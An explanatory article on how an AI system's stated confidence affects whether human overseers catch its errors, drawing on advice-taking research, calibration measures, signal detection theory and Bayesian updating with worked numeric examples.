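# How an AI advisor's stated confidence affects whether human overseers catch its errors

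## What does it mean for an overseer to catch an AI's error, and how is it measured?

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's output and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies pay people to check AI output whether or not they are legally required to. The AI's answer often comes with a stated confidence level, which might help the person catch wrong answers or lead them to accept more of them.

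A rater who checks factual sentences for a living might see one that gives the year a bridge opened. Next to it is an AI's verdict, "Accurate", marked "92% confident". The rater can choose whether to look the bridge up, then must accept or reject the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave paid raters a task much like this one. They calculated the confidence figure by running the AI 50 times on the same sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict, so 92% would mean 46 runs out of 50.

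An overseer checks an AI's output and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes error detection as two tasks, recognising that an output is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. An overseer can fail at either one. For example, one overseer might not suspect that a date is wrong, while another might suspect it but accept the date because the AI stated 92% confidence.

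Stated confidence is whatever the AI's output conveys about how sure it is. It can be a percentage, a label such as "high", or a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

### Calibration and discrimination

How much the rater should make of "92%" depends on two properties of the AI's confidence, and it's easy to confuse them.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an AI is well calibrated, 92% of the verdicts it gives with 92% confidence should be right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write this condition as Pr(c = 1 | p) = p, where p is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the AI's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result is called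 the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

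An AI that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its wrong answers carry the same confidence as its right ones. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated and still give no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

An AI can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated, for example if it states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. A rater who had worked out this pattern could catch every error, but one who took the 95% at face value would catch hardly any.

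A rater would like something in between these oddities. Suppose the AI gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. It marks 80 of them "90%", and 72 of those are right. It marks the other 20 "40%", and 8 of those are right. Both figures are calibrated, and the AUROC is 0.75. Suppose also that the rater has time to look up only the 20 verdicts marked 40%. These include 12 of the AI's 20 errors. The other 8 errors are among the verdicts marked 90%, where a trusting rater is least likely to look, so even good confidence ratings make some errors easier to catch and others easier to miss.

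### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists were studying how people use advice well before the advice came from AI. Most of this work uses an experimental design called the judge-advisor system, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. It runs as follows:

1. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, typically with a number such as the distance between two cities.
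2. The judge sees an advisor's answer. The experimenter may add information about the advisor, such as expertise or confidence.
3. The judge gives a final answer, sometimes with a payment for accuracy.

Because the experimenter has the judge's answer from both before and after, the advisor's influence becomes a simple ratio, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

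Suppose a judge first estimates a distance at 400 km, the advisor says 500 km, and the judge settles on 430 km. The weight of advice is (430 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.30. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. Most people move less than halfway toward the advice.

The ratio measures only how much the advice influenced the judge, not whether it made the estimate more accurate. It is 0.30 whether the true distance is 510 km, in which case the judge's error fell from 110 km to 80 km, or 410 km, in which case the error rose from 10 km to 20 km. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

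The measure is also hard to apply to the rater, who can't move 30% of the way from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". For verdicts like these, researchers count decisions instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. A cruder measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that agreement can't distinguish a person who relied on the AI from one who would have given the same answer anyway. If a rater and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the items even if the rater never sees the AI's answers.

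Ibrahim and colleagues also doubt that the whole scheme works for chatbots, where an answer may be partly right and the person's view forms over many turns, with no clear "before" and "after". That's a fair worry about open-ended use, but it matters less for the rater with the bridge, who faces one claim and one verdict.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the unassisted baseline

Judging whether the AI's influence was good or bad requires knowing who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is correct. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is under-reliance.

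Oversight research is best served by strict definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice when one would have rejected that answer, or given the correct one, without the AI. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice that would have fixed one's own mistake. Both depend on what a person would have done without the advice, so measuring them requires an unassisted baseline, which is how well comparable people do on the same items with no AI advice. Many researchers use the terms more loosely. For example, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, and their review of 22 experiments found no agreed set of metrics.

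*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) shows why measuring over-reliance on AI advice requires a baseline of how often people err without it. In one session, 131 people sorted images into two categories on their own (real photographs versus AI-generated ones in one version, abstract shapes in another). In a later session, they sorted the images again with labels that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong at random. People followed 45% of the wrong labels, but the task was hard, and judging from their average performance in the first session, they would have got about a third of the images wrong without help. The wrong labels therefore increased errors by perhaps a dozen percentage points, so reporting only the 45% would overstate their effect several times over.

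Experimenters get their baselines in different ways, and the choice can affect their results. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used the judge-advisor sequence, where each person's own first answer serves as the baseline. This is convenient and gives an answer for every item, but it also changes the behavior being measured. Jain and colleagues note earlier evidence that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. A rater who sees "Accurate, 92% confident" from the start has made no such commitment, so experiments with the sequence may make overseers look more independent than they would be at work.

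Using a separate group of unassisted people avoids this but yields only averages, which can show that over-reliance happened without showing which acceptances were over-reliant. The group needs to see the same items because a real AI may make most of its mistakes on sentences that people also find hard, whereas wrong labels planted at random are as easy to spot as any others.

To isolate the effect of stated confidence, researchers also need a condition in which raters see the AI's verdict without a confidence level. Comparing unassisted raters with raters who see "Accurate, 92% confident" mixes the effect of the verdict with the effect of the number.

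Even when all these conditions are met, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an overseer catches errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong. A rater who sees only the verdicts rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones, making 12 + 64 = 76 correct decisions. When the same rater also sees a high confidence figure beside every verdict, they reject only 8 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones, making 8 + 73 = 81 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the number of errors caught falls by a third. Because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones four to one, a modest improvement on the right ones outweighs a serious decline on the wrong ones. This imbalance grows as the AI becomes more accurate.

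### Catching errors as signal detection

Signal detection theory can distinguish whether the rater in that example got worse at spotting errors or just less willing to object. Psychologists first developed it for judgments such as whether a faint tone was present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to overseers, with the AI's errors in place of the tone.

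The theory assumes that each verdict leaves the overseer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong verdicts arouse more of it on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap, so that some right verdicts look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Rejecting a wrong verdict is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Write H for the share of wrong verdicts that the overseer rejects and F for the share of right verdicts that the overseer rejects. Two measures follow:

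d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the overseer's average suspicion of wrong verdicts and of right ones. An overseer who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, which lies midway between the two averages when c is 0. A positive c means the overseer leans towards accepting verdicts, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting them.

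Calculating d′ requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion. An overseer who rejects everything catches every error but has a d′ of 0, because they also reject every correct answer. The paper also gives a correction for perfect hit rates. If an overseer catches all 5 errors, z(1) is infinite, so the analyst adds half a hit and one item, and uses 5.5/6 = 0.92 as the hit rate.

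Here is the invented rater again, with the measures filled in:

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right verdicts rejected, of 80 | 16 | 7 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 | 81 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | 0.80 |

In the first column, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives the d′ of 1.09 and the c of 0.29. In the second, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.09) is −1.34. Sensitivity has hardly changed. The rater is exactly as good at telling wrong verdicts from right ones as before, and much readier to accept both. (This reading relies on the standard assumption that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong verdicts.)

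Whether the shift in c from 0.29 to 0.80 is a mistake depends on how bad it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a right verdict. Peh and colleagues give the rule for calculating the best threshold from these stakes and how common errors are. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, if the two mistakes are equally bad, this rater's best c is about 1.27. That is even more accepting than 0.80, and the rater would catch fewer than 5 of the 20 errors. If missing an error is four times as bad, the best c is 0, and the rater should catch about 14 errors while wrongly rejecting about 23 right verdicts. People who hire overseers to catch errors presumably consider missed errors much worse, so for them the shift is a loss even if it improves accuracy.

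Peters and Scharlau found a similar pattern of overall gain and hidden harm in real data. They used d′ to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. Average d′ rose from 0.95 when people worked alone to 1.83 when they saw the supposed AI's labels. With labels, d′ was 2.46 on correctly labelled images but only 0.28 on wrongly labelled ones, so people did far worse on the AI's errors than they had on their own.

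Some researchers, including Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond AI advice*, code the rates the other way round, counting following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. They also look only at cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's advice. Across ten datasets, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of such cases when it was right and rejected it in 80% when it was wrong. In the coding used here, H is 0.80 and F is 0.66, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. So people who already hold an opposing answer lean towards rejection, and they reject good advice nearly as readily as bad. The figures leave out everyone who had no answer of their own when the advice arrived, so they don't show that overseers in general are too suspicious.

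An AI's stated confidence could change an overseer's d′ or c. The AI that states 80% confidence every time gives the rater no help in telling its wrong verdicts from its right ones, so any benefit must come from a change in c. With the AI that divided its verdicts into "90%" and "40%", a rater who rejected everything marked 40%, without reading any of it, would have an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.10, for a d′ of 1.53. That is higher than the invented rater's unaided d′, and a rater who combined the labels with their own judgment could do better still. But stated confidence may also lower d′ if, for example, "92% confident" persuades the rater not to look up the bridge, which leaves the rater with less evidence.

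What the experiments need to establish, then, is whether stated confidence improves overseers' discernment or only shifts their readiness to accept.

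## How much weight do people give to advice that differs from their own view?

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, coined the term "egocentric discounting" for the habit of moving less than halfway towards advice, which gives one's own opinion more weight than an advisor's when both deserve equal weight. Discounting an AI's advice could help oversight by making the overseer harder to mislead, but this depends on how people discount and on whether they discount wrong advice more than right advice.

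### The size of the discount

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) ran a typical judge-advisor experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The advice on each question was an estimate that a computer picked at random from 50 earlier answers. Each final answer with a better-than-average score earned a small bonus. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. They had no good reason to favour their own estimates, which were off by an average of 56 years, compared with about 50 for the advisors' estimates.

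Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own view towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. The difference between 32% and 37% was not statistically significant.

Of the factors that Bailey and colleagues tested together, only how the advisor was described predicted how much weight people gave the advice. Age, gender, national culture and the actual accuracy of the advice did not. If the same holds for AI advisors, people will weigh a well-regarded system's answer roughly according to its reputation, even when the answer is wrong.

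The true average may be lower than 39%. The meta-analysis found signs that studies reporting low weights on advice are missing from the literature, and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero rather than as a negative weight.

### When 50% is the right benchmark

To call discounting a mistake, one needs to know the right weight. The usual benchmark is 50%, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of their random error. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the general rule. Suppose the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent and centred on the truth, with variances σ_J² and σ_A². Then:

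best weight of advice = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 when the judge's and advisor's errors have equal variance, 0.75 when the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, and 0.25 when the advisor's is three times the judge's. In the last case, someone who moves a quarter of the way toward the advice is weighting it correctly. An overseer who moves only halfway toward the advice of a far more accurate AI is under-relying on it. Bailey and colleagues raise this point about their own figure of 48% for expert advisors, which looks close to ideal only if the experts were no more accurate than the judges.

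The rule changes if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, it becomes:

best weight of advice = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

An overseer and an AI that find the same items hard make correlated errors. When two people are equally skilled, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5, but averaging helps less as the correlation between their errors (ρ) rises. It removes half the error variance when ρ is 0 and only a tenth when ρ is 0.8. When they are unequally skilled, correlation shifts the best weight towards the better one. In the example where the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight on the advice from 0.75 to 0.94.

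When a judge and an advisor are equally accurate, giving the advice too little weight adds only a little error. A judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice is left with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the original error variance, against 50% for one who moves halfway. The students in Yaniv's study gave advice little weight but still cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight was 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave, and that adding 0.17 on every question would have cut their remaining error by only 3 to 6%.

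### Declining, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one in which 70% of people ignore it and 30% adopt it outright. Real groups show a mixture of these patterns. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and the remaining 20% were in between. Bednarik and Schultze cite four earlier experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people chose either their own estimate or the advisor's outright close to half the time.

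Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore split advice-taking into two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. Only a person who compromises goes on to the second stage, which is deciding how far to move. The average weight is then:

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

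If 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% compromise with an average weight of 0.4, the overall average weight is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30. The model estimates each stage separately, so it can show, for example, that distant advice makes people more likely to decline without changing how far those who compromise move.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied this kind of model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised between their own view and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice outright. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between the people in them, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

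The mix of partial and all-or-nothing responses affects accuracy. Moving 30% of the way towards an equally skilled advisor's estimate on every question reduces a person's error variance by 42%. There is no reduction if they adopt the advice on a random 30% of questions and ignore it on the rest, because every final answer is still one person's unaided estimate. All-or-nothing responses improve accuracy only for people who can tell which estimate is better.

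### Why people discount

Yaniv and Kleinberger explain that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's. If so, people who know more about a topic should discount more, because more evidence for their own answer comes to mind. Yaniv found this pattern. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

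Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants averaged other people's estimates when combining them, but often ignored advice when revising an estimate of their own. Feedback about past accuracy was the same in both tasks. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither participants' access to their own reasons nor an inflated view of their own ability explained the difference well.

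In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped the labels on some questions, so that participants saw their own earlier answer presented as "advice" and a different answer presented as their own. If people discount advice because of the real reasons behind their own answers, they should lean towards the so-called advice. Bailey and colleagues cite this work as a challenge to the access account.

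Confidence in one's first answer is a better-supported explanation, because experimenters can vary it. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025) had participants estimate percentages under conditions that left them more or less certain, then showed them a peer's estimate. Participants gave the peer's estimate an average weight of 0.37, and less when they were more certain. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) found the same pattern, with an average weight of 0.39. Anchoring may also contribute. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) describes it as sticking so closely to the first estimate that one thinks too little about the advice.

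### Is discounting rational?

In the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits suited to life outside the laboratory, where some advisors are careless or self-interested. The previous chapter, *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, reports simulations in which agents inherit, with small mutations, a degree of bias towards their own opinion and can't learn which advisors are good. The simulations showed that such a bias can evolve, for instance where advisors sometimes mislead.

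Jaquiery also asked people to estimate dates with help from two advisors, who produced their advice in exactly the same way. Jaquiery told them that one advisor would always give the best advice they could and that the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when participants rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. This comparison included only 15 people, but the result matched that of an earlier experiment with the same design.

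Suspicion lowers the weight people give to advice, but even participants who had every assurance of the advisor's honesty gave the advice too little weight. They gave it 0.67, while the best weight under Bednarik and Schultze's formula was roughly 0.85. The advice was off by an average of about 8 years, compared with 19 for the participants' first estimates.

Discounting advice is easy to defend as a general policy towards unknown advisors. Moving halfway towards the advice makes a judge less accurate if the advisor's error variance is more than 3 times the judge's own, while moving 30% of the way does so only if it is more than about 5.7 times. The smaller move has the small disadvantage described earlier, leaving 58% of the error variance instead of 50% when judge and advisor are equally accurate. It's harder to defend how people use information about their advisors. They barely distinguish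 an advisor described as poor from one described neutrally, and they are cautious with good advisors too.

Another defence of discounting advice is based on social influence rather than accuracy. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (2021) presents an evolutionary model in which people who rely on their own judgment are right less often, but gain influence because others want to hear independent opinions. That may explain why the habit persists, but it gives an overseer no reason to think that discounting advice improves their decisions.

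### Advice from algorithms

Psychologists have found both algorithm aversion, where people give an algorithm less weight than a human advisor, and algorithm appreciation, where they give it more. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) cites evidence of aversion in which people adjusted less towards the same advice when it was labelled "statistical". Yaniv describes a 1995 forecasting study by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical one, which puts the weight of advice near a third, similar to that for human advisors.

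Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in experiments published in 2019. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data with their two-stage model, they traced the effect to the first stage, where both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright. The effect did not come from compromisers moving further toward the advice. Outright adoption is worse for oversight than compromise because people take on the algorithm's full error. Another talk in the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis also reported appreciation and no aversion.

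People can prefer algorithms to human advisors and still discount both, and Berger and colleagues found that people were often reluctant to switch to an AI's correct answer. People may also think highly of an AI advisor without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. This is a reason not to infer how much weight people give advice from how much they say they trust the advisor. It isn't evidence of under-reliance, because a donation has no correct answer.

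### Does discounting protect against an AI's errors?

Suppose the true value is 100, the overseer's own estimate is also 100, and the AI advises 160. If the overseer gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the final answer is 100 + 0.3 × (160 − 100) = 118. Discounting the advice reduces the error from 60 to 18, but the overseer has still moved away from a correct estimate without catching the AI's error, and a later reviewer may find 118 less suspicious than 160.

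Suppose ten overseers all start at 100 and get the same advice. If seven reject it and three adopt it in full, the average weight is again 0.3 and the average answer is again 118, but seven overseers have caught the error completely and three have missed it completely. An employer therefore can't tell from the average weight of advice how many errors its overseers catch.

Moving partway toward wrong advice can still improve an overseer's estimate if the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. For example, if the true value is 100, an overseer who starts at 70 and moves 30% of the way to 160 ends at 97. This is why averaging works so well in estimation experiments. Compromise makes the estimate worse when the overseer was already right or when the advice leads further from the truth.

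In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated advice at set distances from each student's own estimate, and half of it pointed away from the truth. Students showed only a little discernment, giving the misleading advice weights between 0.18 and 0.34 and the advice that pointed toward the truth weights between 0.27 and 0.42.

The more knowledgeable students gave misleading advice less weight when it was further from their own estimate. The weight was 0.29 when the advice was about 18 years away and 0.18 when it was about 72 years away. But the more distant advice still moved their estimates about 13 years further from the truth, compared with about 5 years for the closer advice. The less knowledgeable students gave the most distant misleading advice a weight of 0.34, which moved their estimates about 25 years further from the truth.

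An error may also affect later answers. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that advice on one question changed people's unaided first estimates on later questions. In their experiments these estimates improved, particularly with accurate advisors, but they warn that a judge who is stuck with one poor advisor might pick up that advisor's bias.

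### Accept-or-reject decisions and the overseer's own confidence

A rater who must accept or reject a verdict can't limit an error by giving the advice partial weight, so discounting the advice means keeping their own answer. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. In 13 of those, the person's first answer was right, and people kept it 80% of the time, which stopped about 10 errors. In the other 10 or so, the person's first answer was also wrong, so keeping it didn't help. Overall, keeping the first answer stopped fewer than half of the AI's errors.

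People also rejected correct advice. The AI was right and the person was wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and people refused the correction in roughly 14 of those 21.

People are less likely to adopt advice that differs from their own view when they are more confident in that view. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students abstract visual puzzles with eight possible answers. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then switch. On the 206 trials where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The odds of adoption fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right.

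This result is suggestive, but the sample was small. Cohen and colleagues came up with the analysis after the experiment, and the students all had backgrounds in science and technology and contributed fewer than eight trials each on average. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so the students who tend to feel sure may also be the ones who dislike changing their minds. The 2025 experiments on percentages did vary people's certainty, which makes a causal link more plausible.

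Even a solid link between confidence and resistance to advice wouldn't show that confident overseers catch more errors. Resistance helps only if people are surer when they are right, and these students rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average although they solved only 37% of the puzzles on their own. Cohen and colleagues point out that a confident person who resists the AI's advice is protected from its errors but does worse when the AI is right.

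A rater who sees "Accurate, 92% confident" from the start has no answer of their own yet. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that holding a prior opinion biases people against advice, which suggests that this rater would discount the AI's answer less than one who answered first. The rater may also be more influenced by the stated 92%, because in both of the 2025 experiments a peer's confidence swayed people most when they were unsure of their own answer.

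## Why does a confident advisor persuade, and when does confidence backfire?

Overseers should consider an AI's stated confidence if the AI tends to be right when it is confident, because that confidence is then evidence about whether its verdict is correct. In the simplest case, probability theory gives exactly how much this evidence should change an overseer's mind.

### How far confidence should move an overseer

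The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that something is true. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 95% chance (odds of 19 to 1) has 2.94, and a 5% chance has −2.94. Let p be the probability an overseer gives the AI's answer before learning the AI's confidence, c. If c is calibrated and rests on evidence independent of the overseer's, the overseer should add the two:

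new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(c / (1 − c))

Suppose an overseer gives the AI's answer a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then states 95% confidence. An overseer who takes that number at face value adds the two log-odds, −0.85 + 2.94 ≈ 2.10, and ends at about 89%. But suppose this AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 95%. An overseer who knew that would add 0.85 instead of 2.94 and end at exactly 50%. Taking the stated confidence at face value therefore makes the overseer about 39 percentage points too confident in the answer.

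Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, and Bayes' theorem also multiplies odds. It multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) shows that its family of rules for combining opinions matches standard Bayesian updating under a simple assumption about how likely the other person's opinion is if the claim is true or false. An advisor who started at even odds and ended at 95% must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, so the overseer can multiply their own odds by 19 without seeing that evidence.

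*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes learning from another person's opinion as adding their evidence to one's own, rather than averaging the two opinions. Suppose two people see 40 flips of the same coin between them, one seeing 5 heads and the other 15. *Updating on the evidence of others* shows that averaging their opinions about the coin's bias gives a curve with two humps, while multiplying and rescaling them gives the single-peaked curve of someone who saw all 40 flips. Averaging suits noisy estimates of a distance, but it wastes some of the evidence when two opinions are based on separate evidence. If an overseer and an AI independently reach 80% confidence, the average is 80%, but their combined evidence supports 94%.

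The rule also assumes that the AI's confidence starts from even odds, which is often false. If an AI is right about 80% of the time, and the overseer already took that into account in estimating 30%, then adding the AI's full log-odds counts the 80% twice. The overseer should subtract ln(0.8/0.2), which lowers the result from 89% to 67%. By the same reasoning, if this AI states 80% confidence, the overseer's estimate should not change.

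The rule also gives too high an answer when the overseer and the AI share evidence. If both have read the same web page and each reached 80%, the rule gives 94%, but the page still supports only 80%. The rule can also give too low an answer. If the AI has considered everything the overseer knows and more, its calibrated 95% already accounts for the overseer's reasons for doubt, and the overseer should move to 95% rather than the rule's 89%. An overseer who sees only a percentage can't tell how much of the evidence behind it they already have.

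### The confidence heuristic

In three experiments, college students tended to prefer an overconfident financial advisor to a reasonably well-calibrated one (Price and Stone, 2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*). Both advisors were fictional, and each judged the chances that a series of stocks would rise. The overconfident advisor leaned the same way as the other on each stock but more strongly, giving 80%, for example, where the other gave 65%. Both were right about the same number of stocks, 18 out of 24 according to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). Two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

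Students also thought that more confident advisors were more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, that they had got more stocks right. Price and Stone explain this with the confidence heuristic, a shortcut in which people treat an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

The students' preference also has a more reasonable explanation. Whenever the two advisors were right, the overconfident one had given a higher probability to what happened. Anyone who compared them stock by stock would have seen the overconfident advisor do better 18 times and worse 6 times. The overconfident advisor looks worse only when one considers how large each advisor's errors were. Suppose one advisor always says 75%, another always says 90%, and both are right 75% of the time. The first has the smaller average squared error, 0.19 against 0.21, even though the second does better on three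 stocks out of four. An overseer who remembers an AI's confident successes could misjudge it in the same way.

People can prefer confident advisors without wanting certainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a judgment that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked a "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

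Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that, in all but one of their studies, participants chose an advisor's forecast over their own more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. So an AI may become more persuasive when it adds an honest range to its estimate, even if its designer intended the range as a warning.

### What a confident mistake costs

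Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that mistakes damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of unconfident ones. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either confident or unsure, and either did or did not make an error about when a thief left the victim's room. The confident witness was more credible than the unsure one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. In the second, 103 participants judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but favoured the other after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities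 earlier that day.

Overseers are right to penalize an advisor more harshly for confident mistakes. When a calibrated AI says it is 95% sure, it is wrong 5% of the time, while an overconfident AI that is right only 70% of the time at that stated confidence is six times as likely to be wrong. An overseer who had thought an AI equally likely to be either kind should, after one such error, put the chance that it is overconfident at 86%. Right answers are much weaker evidence, because the calibrated AI gives them only 1.36 times as often, so it would take about six in a row to cancel one error.

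Whether the advisor had good grounds for confidence matters as well. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know*, concluded that credibility depends on whether sources were justified in believing what they believed. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated one of their experiments online with 108 people. Two witnesses to a car accident identified the same passenger, one with confidence and one without:

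| What participants had learned | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 63% |
| Both witnesses had named the wrong person | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin who was friends with the driver | 63% |

The confident witness's credibility rating did not recover quite as fully, falling from 4.38 out of 6 to 2.67 and then rising to 4.07. A second experiment, with 109 people, tested the reverse case. Belief in the confident witness rose from 65% to 74% when the identification proved correct, then fell to 49% when security footage showed that the witnesses could not have seen the passenger's face. People penalised the witness for a lucky guess, but a rater who sees "92%" without the AI's source can't do the same, because they can't tell well-founded confidence from luck.

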